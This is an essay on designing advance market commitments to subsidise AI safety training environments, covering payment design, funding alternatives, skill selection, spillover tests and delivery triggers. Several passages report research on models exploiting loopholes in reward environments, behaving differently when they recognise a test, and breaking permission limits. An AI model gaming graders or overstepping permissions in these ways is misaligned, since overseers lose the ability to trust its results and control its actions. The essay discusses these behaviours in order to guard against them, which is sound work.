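Once a task is finished, it matters less whether the sponsor pays the builder or the developer. The developer that values the task at $3,500 breaks even if the sponsor gives the builder $900 and the fee falls from $2,000 to $1,100. It also breaks even if the fee stays at $2,000 and the sponsor gives the developer the $900. The choice matters more before the task exists, or when the sponsor wants evidence that the developer trained on the task.

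**Paying the builder** gives it a reason to start work. The developer still pays part of the price, which preserves the market test for tasks that are hard to specify, such as finding errors in alignment research. A top-up to the builder doesn't help, though, if the developer won't devote computing power to the training. The builder could pass some of its top-up on to the developer, but that would look like a kickback and give both companies a reason to stage a small amount of training and split the proceeds.

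**Paying the developer** addresses the computing cost directly. It also gives the sponsor some leverage, because the developer holds the training records and the sponsor can make payment conditional on access to them. The nearest match in Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué's *The Case for More Pull Financing* (2023) is a subsidy that depends on how much of a product people use and is due only once use reaches a minimum level. They recommend it when take-up is the main problem, but in 2023 they could list no examples of it.

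A sponsor that pays the developer may end up paying for worthless training. A developer that receives $900 towards $2,400 of computing still spends $1,500 of its own, so it has a reason to pick useful tasks. If the computing costs it only $600, it makes $300 even by running a useless task. A payment to the developer should therefore stay well below a cautious estimate of what the training costs. Paying the developer also gives the builder only indirect assurance, since the developer could collect the money and still drive a hard bargain over the licence.

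**Splitting the payment** fits the way the costs arise, because the builder makes a task once while each developer that trains on it uses computing power. If four developers each valued the task at $1,500, the sponsor could pay the builder $2,000 and each developer $900, or $5,600 in total. That is $1,400 per developer, compared with $2,900 if only one took part. The drawback is a more complicated contract, with two prices to set and two sets of claims to check.

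**A joint pledge by developers** might make a subsidy unnecessary. If two developers each valued the task at $3,500, each could pay $1,000 towards the builder's $2,000 cost. With $2,400 for computing, each would spend $3,400 and gain $100. The sponsor would organise the purchase and perhaps guarantee it, at little cost to itself.

Developers have pooled money for safety before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund alongside several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But that fund makes research grants, so the companies did not have to agree on what to train their models on. Companies that keep their training priorities confidential may be reluctant to draw up a joint list of environments to buy. Each would also prefer the others to pay, and rivals that buy together would need advice on competition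 law. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué recommend buyers' clubs for markets with many small purchasers, whereas this market has a few large ones. A joint pledge also would not help developers in the $1,500 case, because each would still lose money on the computing.

By default, a sponsor should pay the builder and require the developer to contribute. It should also pay developers only if they have turned down good tasks that were free. If two or more developers say they want the same skill, the sponsor should try a joint pledge before adding that payment.

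### When another kind of funding is better

Nan Ransohoff, who has led Frontier, proposes three tests for whether an advance market commitment fits, and Renaissance Philanthropy reproduces them. First, uncertainty about buyers must be holding back the people who could develop a solution. Second, the sponsor must be able to describe the product, at least in part, without knowing who is best placed to make it. Third, the product must need further support after its invention, until a long-term market takes over.

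Demand for environments for patching software is probably not uncertain enough to need a commitment, because builders can see that developers buy coding tasks. Environments for finding errors in alignment research meet that condition better, but they are harder to describe. The long-term market is doubtful for both kinds of subsidised task. Frontier hopes that governments will eventually buy carbon removal, but a developer that captures only 15% of the benefit of a skill this year may capture no more in five years. The sponsor would then have to keep paying or accept that the training will stop.

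**Grants** are better than commitments when nobody knows how to grade the skill. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits others, so the market probably supplies too little of it and public grants remain essential. The first reliable grader for research criticism would also have large upfront costs, and other builders could copy its method.

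Whether a commitment fits also depends on the number of capable builders. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) compares grants with rewards for success when each firm knows its own costs and chances better than the funder does. Suppose an attempt costs $100,000. A grant of that size will attract any builder, but a builder with a 50% chance of success needs a reward of at least $200,000, and one with a 10% chance needs at least $1 million. A reward therefore discourages builders who expect to fail, which is useful when there are many to choose from, but it becomes very expensive when the sponsor needs nearly all of them to try.

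Sayed and Snyder find that grants alone are cheaper than rewards alone if there are few firms or if the funder wants a very high chance of success. The cheapest scheme in their model nearly always includes some reward for success, and often a grant as well. These results come from a preliminary draft and assume that firms can easily finance their work. Small builders often couldn't, which strengthens the case for combining grants with rewards.

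One such mixture is to pay for milestones. NASA paid SpaceX fixed sums for reaching specified stages in developing the Falcon 9 rocket. Renaissance Philanthropy puts NASA's initial investment at roughly $400 million, against an estimated $1.7 billion to $4 billion under its traditional contracts. A builder could receive similar payments for a working grader and a first batch of tasks, with the rest depending on training.

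**Bounties** suit small jobs that many people can do and a reviewer can check quickly. Barber and Denain report that the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on published benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research exercises. Bounties are less suitable for a large set of related tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling quality were hard. A sponsor that buys tasks one at a time has to do that management work itself.

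**Prizes** suit a clear goal that could be reached in many ways. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, recommends them when the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to verify, but doubts that most alignment problems can be specified precisely enough for a prize. Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results, so teams may duplicate one another's work.

The judging can go badly wrong. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay from May 2026, recounts that the XPRIZE organisation changed the rules partway through one competition and then awarded no grand prize. Several teams had passed its objective tests but failed the judges' subjective assessment. The same essay praises the Netflix Prize, which paid $1 million for better predictions of film ratings and measured them against a test set.

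A sponsor could copy the Netflix design to obtain a grader. Experts would assess several hundred criticisms of research papers, and the sponsor would keep those assessments secret. The prize would go to the team whose grader agreed with the experts most often and resisted attempts to fool it. The sponsor could then open an advance market commitment for tasks that used the grader, with a much clearer specification than was possible before.

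**Direct purchase** is simplest when the sponsor already knows which builder it wants and what that builder should make. It avoids the expense of designing an open scheme, but the sponsor gives up the chance that an unknown builder would do better. The sponsor also has to decide what to do with the environment afterwards, and the obvious choice is to give it away.

**Free release** is a serious challenge to the case for a commitment. If the licence fee is the obstacle, a sponsor could buy the environment and publish it, without having to calculate top-ups or inspect training records. Whether that costs less depends on what the builder gives up. Exclusive deals sell for 4 to 5 times the ordinary price, so a builder with other customers might want $8,000 to $10,000 to let the sponsor give away a $2,000 task. At $900 for each developer that trains, top-ups would be cheaper unless about nine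 or more developers took part. But if nobody else would have bought the task, the builder might accept the $2,000 it cost to make, and free release would be cheaper once three developers used it.

Giving tasks away provides the builder with no income for keeping them difficult enough for newer models, and a developer still won't train on them if it values the skill at less than the cost of computing. The sponsor may also be unsure whether anyone has trained on them. Even so, free release is probably the better choice for a small collection of tasks that won't need much updating.

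| Tool | When it is the best choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nobody can grade the skill yet, or very few teams could try | The sponsor pays for failures |
| Bounty | Many people can make small tasks that are easy to check | The sponsor has to manage quality |
| Prize | The goal is clear but the method is unknown | Developers may never use the winning work |
| Direct purchase | One builder is clearly the right one | The sponsor may choose badly |
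| Free release | Developers would train if the licence were free | Builders have little reason to update the tasks |
| Commitment that pays the builder | Several builders could supply tasks, and developers would pay part of the price | It can't cover a developer's computing costs |
| Commitment that pays the developer | Good tasks exist but developers leave them unused | It depends on proof of training |

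### The 2026 proposal

The closest published proposal was an entry in an essay contest run by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* explains that the organisers expected unprecedented sums from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from the new OpenAI foundation. The entry, posted on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in 2026, called for an advance market commitment for AI safety infrastructure. If a vendor built a tool that met a published specification, donors would top up the price of the first $X of usage by qualifying AI companies.

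The essay mainly argues that there are too few grantmakers to distribute the available money. It cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. At Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, three investigators assessed more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the publication Transformer valued at $37.8 billion. Hiring more grantmakers would help, but their number would still limit how much they could spend. Under a commitment, anyone who delivered the result would qualify for payment.

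A commitment needs skilled people to write the specification and check deliveries. *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives a rough estimate, produced with the AI model Claude, that drafting the plan for the vaccine commitment cost $1 million to $2 million, or about 0.1% of a $1.5 billion fund. The same amount would be between a third and two thirds of a $3 million fund for environments.

A narrow market also can't absorb unlimited money. At $900 a task, $100 million would top up about 111,000 tasks, and it is hard to see who would write that many good ones on alignment research. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* makes a similar point about AI safety generally, which is often short of suitable founders and researchers. A large, well-advertised fund might attract some of these people from elsewhere, but training them would take time.

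The proposal is only a sketch. It doesn't specify how large X should be, which companies qualify, how to measure usage or who would check it. It also has no rule for the price after the subsidy ends and no test of whether a company would have bought the tool anyway. The missing test matters because some of these markets already exist. The essay's examples include tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and *The case for AGI safety products* lists Goodfire as a company already building them. The proposal also doesn't mention training environments, which are harder for an outsider to monitor than a tool the vendor runs on its own servers.

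In June 2024, a commenter on Pinsent (2024), *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, said that a group was considering a commitment for "AI safety credits". OscarD suggested one for devices that would restrict data centres to running existing models rather than training new ones. Devices suit a commitment better than environments do because they are easy to count. Neither idea appears to have led to a funded commitment for training environments.

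### Wealthy developers and donors with a stake in them

Critics could fairly object to giving charitable money to some of the richest companies in the world, and argue that the developer should pay for an environment that makes models safer. The best reply is that paying the developer can benefit other people. In the $3,500 case, training produces $10,000 of benefits and the developer captures $3,500, so a $900 top-up secures $6,500 for everybody else, however rich the developer is. This reply fails in the $5,000 case, where the developer would have trained without help. It also weakens over time if developers learn to delay useful training until a sponsor offers to pay.

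A government could instead make developers bear the cost. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, although strict ones cut profits and might drive a provider out of the market. Regulation seems fairer than a subsidy where officials can define what they want and check it. Officials would have difficulty writing an enforceable rule for a skill that experts still struggle to grade, and a voluntary commitment could start sooner.

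Sponsors may also have a separate problem, a conflict of interest. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicted that employees of frontier developers who care deeply about AI safety would become very rich as their companies went public. They are plausible sponsors for a commitment, but they would be subsidising training at their own employer or its competitors. A donor with Anthropic shares would benefit if charitable money reduced Anthropic's costs. Without meaning to favour the company, that donor might also prefer a specification that suited Anthropic's existing plans, or resist rules that opened its records to inspection. Paying the builder doesn't remove the conflict, because a top-up that lowers the licence fee by $900 is worth as much to the developer as a direct payment of $900.

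OscarD suggests that independent judges and clear criteria would reduce, but not eliminate, the reputational risk of taking money from AI company employees. For a commitment, the donors should hand over control before anyone writes the specification, and every developer should face the same published terms. The administrator could also bar the donors' employer from the subsidy and let it buy at full price. That would be the cleanest rule, but with so few frontier developers, it might exclude one of the most willing buyers. Capping the share of the fund that can support any one developer would be a reasonable compromise.

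Independent administration also has to last as long as the contract. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum took over direct management. The Forum's founding members are the four developers that supported the fund. A commitment should name a successor with no ties to the developers, in case its first administrator closes.

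Donors who hold shares in AI developers should sell them and put the cash in an escrow account before builders start work. Kremer and colleagues show that the basic form of commitment gives a supplier no incentive to invest if the donor can still spend the money on something else, and escrow reserves the money for the commitment. Shares in the account would lose value when the industry was struggling, which is also when developers would be most likely to cut their own spending on environments. Selling early does mean giving up possible gains. OscarD points out that a prize donor can leave the money invested until somebody wins, and that high returns could more than double its value.

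## Choosing the skills and writing the eligibility rules

The sponsor has to publish a list of the skills it will pay for and a specification that every task must meet. The choice of skills matters more, because a well-made environment for the wrong skill could pass every technical check and still do little for safety.

### The case for speeding up protective skills

The order in which AI abilities arrive may matter a great deal. If AI systems can recognise orders for dangerous DNA before they can help someone design a pandemic virus, even a lead of a few months could prevent a disaster. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes this argument for tools that help people foresee threats, coordinate, or tackle a specific risk. Forethought expects companies to build the most profitable tools soon after they become possible, so a funder might speed those up by only weeks or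 months, but might speed up less profitable tools by many months or even years. Its recommendations include better training data and better ways to score performance, and a reward environment can supply both.

BlueDot observes that about half of the evaluations published with major models measure general capabilities and the other half measure dangerous ones. Few measure whether a model can do protective work. Such an evaluation would supply most of a training environment, because its scoring rubric can become the grader and its test cases can become tasks. Once a developer trains on those cases, they are no longer a fair test, so the builder also has to write new ones for evaluation.

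One objection is that paying for these skills would speed up AI in general. A model that practises interpretability experiments also practises coding and experimental design, and a builder could put a safety label on ordinary training data. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that automating research in one area may help to automate it in others. It weighs the downside of faster general progress against the benefit of having the protective tool sooner, and expects that downside to be very small for tools far from AI research, such as automated negotiation. This reply is weaker for alignment and interpretability, which are forms of AI research, so a sponsor that pays for those skills should measure how much they speed up other AI work.

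Critics also doubt that anyone can grade alignment research well enough to train on it. In an essay on automating this research, Joe Carlsmith concedes that experts disagree about which existing work is good and that a young field offers few examples to learn from. But Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can check much as they do in other sciences, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. AI systems that did empirical research well could then help develop and test ways to evaluate conceptual research. A sponsor can likewise start with tasks that experiments can check.

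### Choosing among candidate skills

A sponsor could ask four questions about each candidate and drop it at the first clear "no":

1. **Would the skill make AI safer or help people withstand its risks?** The sponsor should be able to name the people who would use it. BlueDot suggests asking safety researchers to keep a log for a couple of weeks of every time an AI tool fails them or slows them down.
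2. **Is the market neglecting it?** Current frontier models should still do it poorly. A trial batch of free tasks can also show whether developers already have their own.
3. **Can a grader score it?** Two experts who mark the same attempts separately should usually agree. If they don't, the sponsor should give a grant for research on grading.
4. **Is it more than a general capability?** BlueDot contrasts better Python coding, which is general, with better use of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research.

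The table applies these questions to four candidates. The verdicts are illustrative judgements, and a sponsor would need to check them against current models.

| Skill | Useful for safety | Neglected | Gradable | Distinct from general capability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an interpretability result | Yes | Probably | Yes, by rerunning the code | Fairly | Fund first |
| Finding planted flaws in alignment research | Yes | Probably | Yes, if experts check the material | Uncertain | Fund a pilot |
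| Calibrated forecasting | Yes, on some topics | Partly | Yes, once the outcome is known | Uncertain | Fund selected topics |
| Patching vulnerabilities | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Mostly coding | Leave to the market, with exceptions |

**Reproducing an interpretability result** is the best starting point because a grader can rerun the experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI evaluator that reads a study, runs its code and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. On 30 pieces of interpretability research, some by people and some by AI agents, the evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could not run the code. A grader that only reads the final report would therefore be a poor choice.

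The model being trained might also recite a published conclusion from memory instead of doing the experiment. A builder can guard against this by changing the data or the model under study so that the published answer no longer applies. Long tasks benefit from partial credit. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) divides 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences into stages with 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 per replication.

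**Finding planted flaws** means that a builder takes a sound study and introduces an error, such as testing a method on the data used to develop it. The grader knows where the error is and can check whether the model finds and explains it. However, a model could score well by criticising everything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earns:

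F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records were unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. That beat five of the 21 real models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The same strategy gets only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. An environment for finding flaws in studies should therefore include sound studies and use a score such as balanced accuracy.

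Sound studies are hard to find because experts can miss errors. The evaluator built by Bai and colleagues caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, and reported 51 more that the experts had missed. If a study labelled as sound contains real errors, the grader will penalise a model for finding them. Experts would therefore have to check these studies closely. The sponsor should also test the model on natural errors, since planted ones may be easier to recognise.

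**Calibrated forecasting** means giving probabilities that match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves, because such rewards treat a confident error and a cautious wrong guess alike. Ordinary training may therefore neglect calibration. But businesses value good forecasts, so a sponsor should fund only questions that few customers would pay for, such as the likely course of an outbreak or the effects of a new AI capability. *FutureWorld* (2026) draws its questions from unfolding events, which keep providing new tasks, and scores the answers against real outcomes.

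**Patching vulnerabilities** is easy to grade, because the grader can run the attack on the repaired program and then check that the program still works. For most software, this skill does not qualify as neglected, because developers already buy large amounts of coding work. A sponsor might make an exception for old software that runs hospitals or water systems, whose owners buy little AI. Each task could disclose the vulnerability and require only the repair, to avoid training models to find new attacks.

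### Skills and dispositions

A skill is something a model can do when asked, such as finding an error in a paper, while a disposition is how it tends to behave, such as whether it admits its own errors. Developers can train both with rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into otherwise ordinary training. On 44 of 53 other evaluations, the model did better than one trained with the same computing power. Training on these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour on other subjects.

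These results are encouraging, but they weaken the case for subsidising dispositions. OpenAI did this work itself, and any developer has a commercial reason to stop its models from deceiving customers. Dispositions are also harder to verify than skills, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A commitment should therefore pay for skills and test dispositions as a safety check.

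It needs that check because training on a skill can also change how a model behaves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four kinds of environment with loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that such exploits can carry over to new tasks and be taught to other models. A badly built environment for safety research could therefore make a model less safe.

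Safer behavior learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared a model trained only to complete tasks with one that also received feedback about respecting limits on its permissions. On a type of task outside that safety training, the first model benefited from breaking the rules in 45.2% of restricted attempts and the second in 27.4%. The comparison covered only 62 attempts by each model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

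### What happens when models train on these tasks

Few experiments have trained models directly on safety research. In the closest example, Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to write plans for alignment experiments (*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, 2026). They collected about 300 research proposals for training and 60 for testing from two fellowship programmes. For each proposal, the model wrote a detailed plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, scored the plans in place of a human expert.

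Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points. When Haiku 4.5 graded its own plans instead, training achieved only 39% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned this weak grader on the expert's written feedback throughout training, which recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many expert assessments. This suggests that a sponsor can support a lot of training with a little expert time, as long as the grader is regularly updated on expert feedback.

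The experiment does not show whether the plans would lead to better research. The final judge was an AI model, nobody had to run the planned experiments, and Haiku 4.5 was far behind today's frontier models. Planning an experiment is also a different skill from spotting a flaw in a finished one.

Forecasting has stronger evidence because forecasts can be scored against real events. Studies usually use the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability, so lower is better. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 1,028 past events, letting it search only news published before each forecast date. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a separate benchmark. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also found better Brier scores and calibration on 965 new questions, and *Future-as-Label*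 (2026) found improvements on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. These gains were on new questions similar in kind to the training questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), notes that one such model had not yet been tested in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

Training on one subject can also improve performance on others, but the pattern is hard to predict. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same amount of training on different subjects. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 and was among the least helpful for other subjects overall. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, found that training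 on mathematics helped with every other subject it tested. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra scores by 21.8%.

Training on tasks without a single right answer can also improve other skills. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat, graded by another model, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. An environment for criticising research might therefore improve a model's general reasoning, even if none of its tasks looks like a mathematics problem.

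### A test of specificity

Spillover is hard to predict, so a sponsor should measure it for each environment before accepting that environment. An independent laboratory could train an open model on part of the environment, then compare its gain on unseen tasks that test the target skill with its gain on general benchmarks. As a control, the laboratory should also train a second copy of the model on an ordinary coding environment with the same amount of computing. This estimates how much the developer would have gained by using its chips in the usual way.

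A gain of ten points means more when a model starts at 80% than when it starts at 20%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, deal with this by measuring how much of the remaining gap a model closes:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Suppose a sponsor tests two environments, both designed to teach models to find flaws in alignment research. The numbers below are invented. Before training, the open model scores 30% on the target skill, 60% on coding and 50% on mathematics.

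| Training environment | Target score after | Coding after | Mathematics after | Target gap closed | Average general gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 62% | 52% | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| B | 44% | 70% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Ordinary coding | 37% | 70% | 56% | 0.10 | 0.185 |

A raises the target score by 21 points out of a possible 70, which closes 0.30 of the gap. It also closes 0.05 of the gap in coding and 0.04 in mathematics, for an average of 0.045. B raises the target score by 14 points, but ordinary coding practice produces half of that gain. B also improves general ability slightly more than ordinary coding practice does.

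The sponsor might require an environment to close at least 0.15 more of the target gap than the control does, and no more than half as much of the general gap as the control does. A meets both requirements and B meets neither. A's target advantage is 0.20, and its general gain is well below the limit of 0.0925.

The control also helps to answer the objection about speeding up AI in general. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing and moves some of it from ordinary coding to A, its model gains less general ability than it otherwise would. If the subsidy persuades the developer to do more training in total, the small general gain from A adds to what the model would have gained anyway. The test can measure the size of the spillover, but not whether the developer moved existing training to A or added more.

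A sponsor could test each skill with several benchmarks made by different people and keep one secret from the builder. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so a single test of "flaw finding" may miss much of the skill. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour they wanted to improve, plus another that they hid from the AI agents designing the training. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

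*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) has a useful mix of benchmarks for general skills: code editing, following instructions, reading long documents, factual reliability and mathematics. It treats improvements on these as a benefit of its environment, but this sponsor would treat them as a drawback.

A's two-point gains could be noise, because a score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The laboratory should use larger benchmarks and repeat each training run at least three times. This need not be expensive for short tasks. Runs in *Where and What to Reward?* took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, so nine such runs would cost at most $729 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Tasks that require a model to run experiments would cost more.

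A small open model is still an imperfect stand-in for a frontier model, which has already been trained extensively on coding and may gain less general ability from the same tasks. The sponsor should use the most capable open model it can afford, and use the result to reject poor environments rather than to forecast their effects precisely.

### The technical specification

An environment can teach the right skill and still be a poor product. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. The checks below illustrate how their interviewees' standards could become conditions for acceptance.

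| Requirement | Check before acceptance |
|---|---|
| Sound grader | Experts mark 200 attempts without seeing the grader's scores, and the sponsor counts wrong passes and wrong failures separately |
| Resistance to reward hacking | A hired team tries to earn high scores without doing the work, and a laboratory trains a model against the grader |
| Solvable tasks | A qualified person who has not seen the answers solves a random sample |
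| Spread of difficulty | Several named models attempt each task 128 times |
| Minimum pass rate | The strongest of those models passes at least 2 to 3% of the time, with a limited allowance for harder tasks |
| Retirement | The sponsor repeats the measurements every quarter and accepts no new tasks with pass rates above about 70% |

**The grader** must score both good and bad attempts correctly. The 200 attempts should include unusual correct answers and persuasive wrong ones, since a weak grader is most likely to misjudge these. The sponsor should also submit the same answer to every task, as in the R-Judge example, to see how high a model could score without any skill.

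Checking for **reward hacking** requires a live training run, because a grader can look sound until a model starts optimising against it. In Ye and Benton's experiments, training a model against a weak grader at first raised the scores an expert gave it, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. The laboratory could copy their method and have an expert reassess the model every 50 to 100 steps. If the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall, the builder has to fix the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees had also seen models use simpler tricks, such as looking up a solution online or finding the repair in a later version of the code. One founder said that checking for such tricks takes "many many iterations", so the sponsor should let builders correct and resubmit their work.

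Even a sound score can go wrong inside a standard training method. Ye and colleagues show that GRPO can distort forecasts when it divides scores by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. Under the Brier score, small differences between those forecasts change the score less if the event happens than if it doesn't, in a ratio of 0.6 to 1.4. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to the outcome with the smaller spread, so the training at first pushes the model towards:

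(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) = 0.84

That target is too high, since 70% was correct, and it moves as the forecasts change. If the forecasts clustered around 84%, the same calculation would give about 92%, so the model could grow steadily more overconfident. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the division. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the Brier score also gives little guidance on hard questions where the model has low confidence. Adding a reward for the correct answer worked better there. A builder should therefore supply training instructions with the grader and show that they work on at least one open model.

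**Difficulty** depends on both the task and the model, so the specification has to name the models. About 8% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2% would show no successes in 128 attempts, and the blind solve helps to separate those from impossible tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees also liked a smooth range of pass rates, for example some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because progress on the easier ones can bring the hardest within reach. The sponsor could let a tenth of the tasks have a pass rate of zero, provided a person had solved each one. Tasks should also draw on related skills, so that learning one helps with the next.

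Retiring a task once the model passes it 70% of the time is a rule of thumb. At that rate, a group of 8 attempts still contains both passes and failures about 94% of the time, so the model can still learn from the task, but a harder one would usually make better use of the computing. At a 95% pass rate, only 34% of groups contain both. Pass rates may jump when someone else releases a new model, and a builder could lose its payment as a result. The sponsor should therefore fix a task's eligibility on the day the builder submits it and guarantee it for a set period, perhaps six months.

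### Fixed rules and expert judgement

A builder can meet every numerical requirement in a specification and still produce tasks that are of little use. For example, it could plant obscure typing errors in research papers for a model to find. These tasks would be solvable, hard to cheat on and suitably difficult, but a model that mastered them would contribute little to alignment research. Having the developer pay some of its own money gives some protection against this, although a developer might buy such tasks to improve its model's general attention to detail.

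The alternative is to let a panel of experts reject work that misses the purpose of the commitment. Builders may not trust the panel, particularly if its members have strong views about which alignment research is worthwhile. Suppose a set of tasks costs $200,000 to make and would pass every fixed check, but the builder sees a 30% chance that the panel will reject it. The builder then needs a payment of $200,000 / 0.7, or about $286,000, to break even on average. The panel's discretion adds about $86,000 to the price, and a small builder that can't afford to lose $200,000 may not take part.

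The sponsor can reduce this risk by using the panel early. A builder would submit a design and about 20 sample tasks before making the rest, and the panel would have a month to decide whether they served the purpose and explain its decision in writing. Its approval would be binding. The remaining tasks would then only have to pass the published checks and match the quality of the approved samples. If the 20 tasks cost $10,000 to make, a rejection would cost the builder that much instead of $200,000.

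The panel will sometimes approve a design that turns out badly, and the specification will need changes as models improve. The sponsor should be able to revise the rules for new designs at fixed dates, but it should honour the old rules for work it has already approved. It should also cap the number of tasks in each approval, so that one bad approval can't use up the fund.

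## Defining delivery and checking it in the developer's records

A task that passes the eligibility rules should earn nothing until a developer trains on it. The contract has to name the event that triggers payment, and an outsider has to be able to confirm it. Some events, such as a signature, are easy to confirm but give the sponsor little information. The sponsor wants a model in use to have a new safety-relevant skill, which is much harder to prove.

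### Six possible triggers

A signed licence proves that a developer has agreed to pay for the right to use the tasks. The administrator can check the contract and the payment in an hour. But the developer may never open the files, and if the builder secretly refunds the fee, the two companies can split the top-up without doing any work.

**Accepted files** prove that the developer received tasks in working order. Checking this takes almost no extra work, since the sponsor has already tested the tasks. The vaccine commitment similarly paid for doses supplied rather than children vaccinated. A dose in a clinic has an obvious use, but a developer may leave tasks unused because it has cancelled a project or because they are too easy for its next model.

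**Use in any training run** requires only that the tasks appear in a run. An auditor could confirm this in a day or so from the run's list of tasks, but a developer can meet the condition with a run done only to qualify, which teaches the model nothing.

**A minimum amount of training** proves that the model made enough attempts, with enough variation in their scores, to learn from. The auditor needs records of the attempts, the scores and the updates to the model's weights, so a first audit might take several weeks. A developer could still cheat by training a small, cheap model that it never intends to use.

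**Use in a released model** proves that the training went into a product. The auditor has to trace the saved weights from the training run through every later stage of training to the release. Even then, the later stages may have erased the skill, or the developer may have put the training into a model that few people use. An honest developer may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

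**A measured skill gain in a released model** comes closest to what the sponsor wants, but it's the hardest trigger to interpret. A model's score for finding flaws in research might rise from 40% to 55% between releases because the developer improved its other training data. To isolate the effect of the tasks, the developer would have to train the model with and without them, which is very expensive at full scale. The developer could also exaggerate the gain by comparing the model with a weak earlier one.

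The score may become easier to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test material. A cryptographic proof then confirms the model's score without revealing the weights. For the operations timed in the paper, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The method scores how well a model predicts given text, so it suits short-answer tests better than long tasks that involve tools. It also can't show which training produced the score.

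A sponsor should pay the builder once a developer completes the minimum amount of training, because the builder doesn't control whether the model is released. If the sponsor also pays the developer, that payment can wait until the model is in use. Skill gains are better used to decide which environments to fund next than to decide whether to pay.

### Setting the minimum

Suppose a sponsor gives a developer 1,000 free tasks and promises $900 for each one "used in training". The developer makes one rollout of each task. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, a 500,000-token rollout costs $7.50, so the developer spends $7,500 and claims $900,000.

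A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from this run, because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, and with only one rollout per task the advantage is always zero. The developer's logs would still accurately show that it used all 1,000 tasks. The same would be true with eight rollouts per task if the model already passed every time.

A better rule would count only qualifying rollouts. A rollout qualifies if it meets two conditions:

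- It belongs to a group of attempts at one task that received at least two different scores from the approved grader.
- The developer used that group to update the model's weights.

The developer in the example has no qualifying rollouts and receives nothing.

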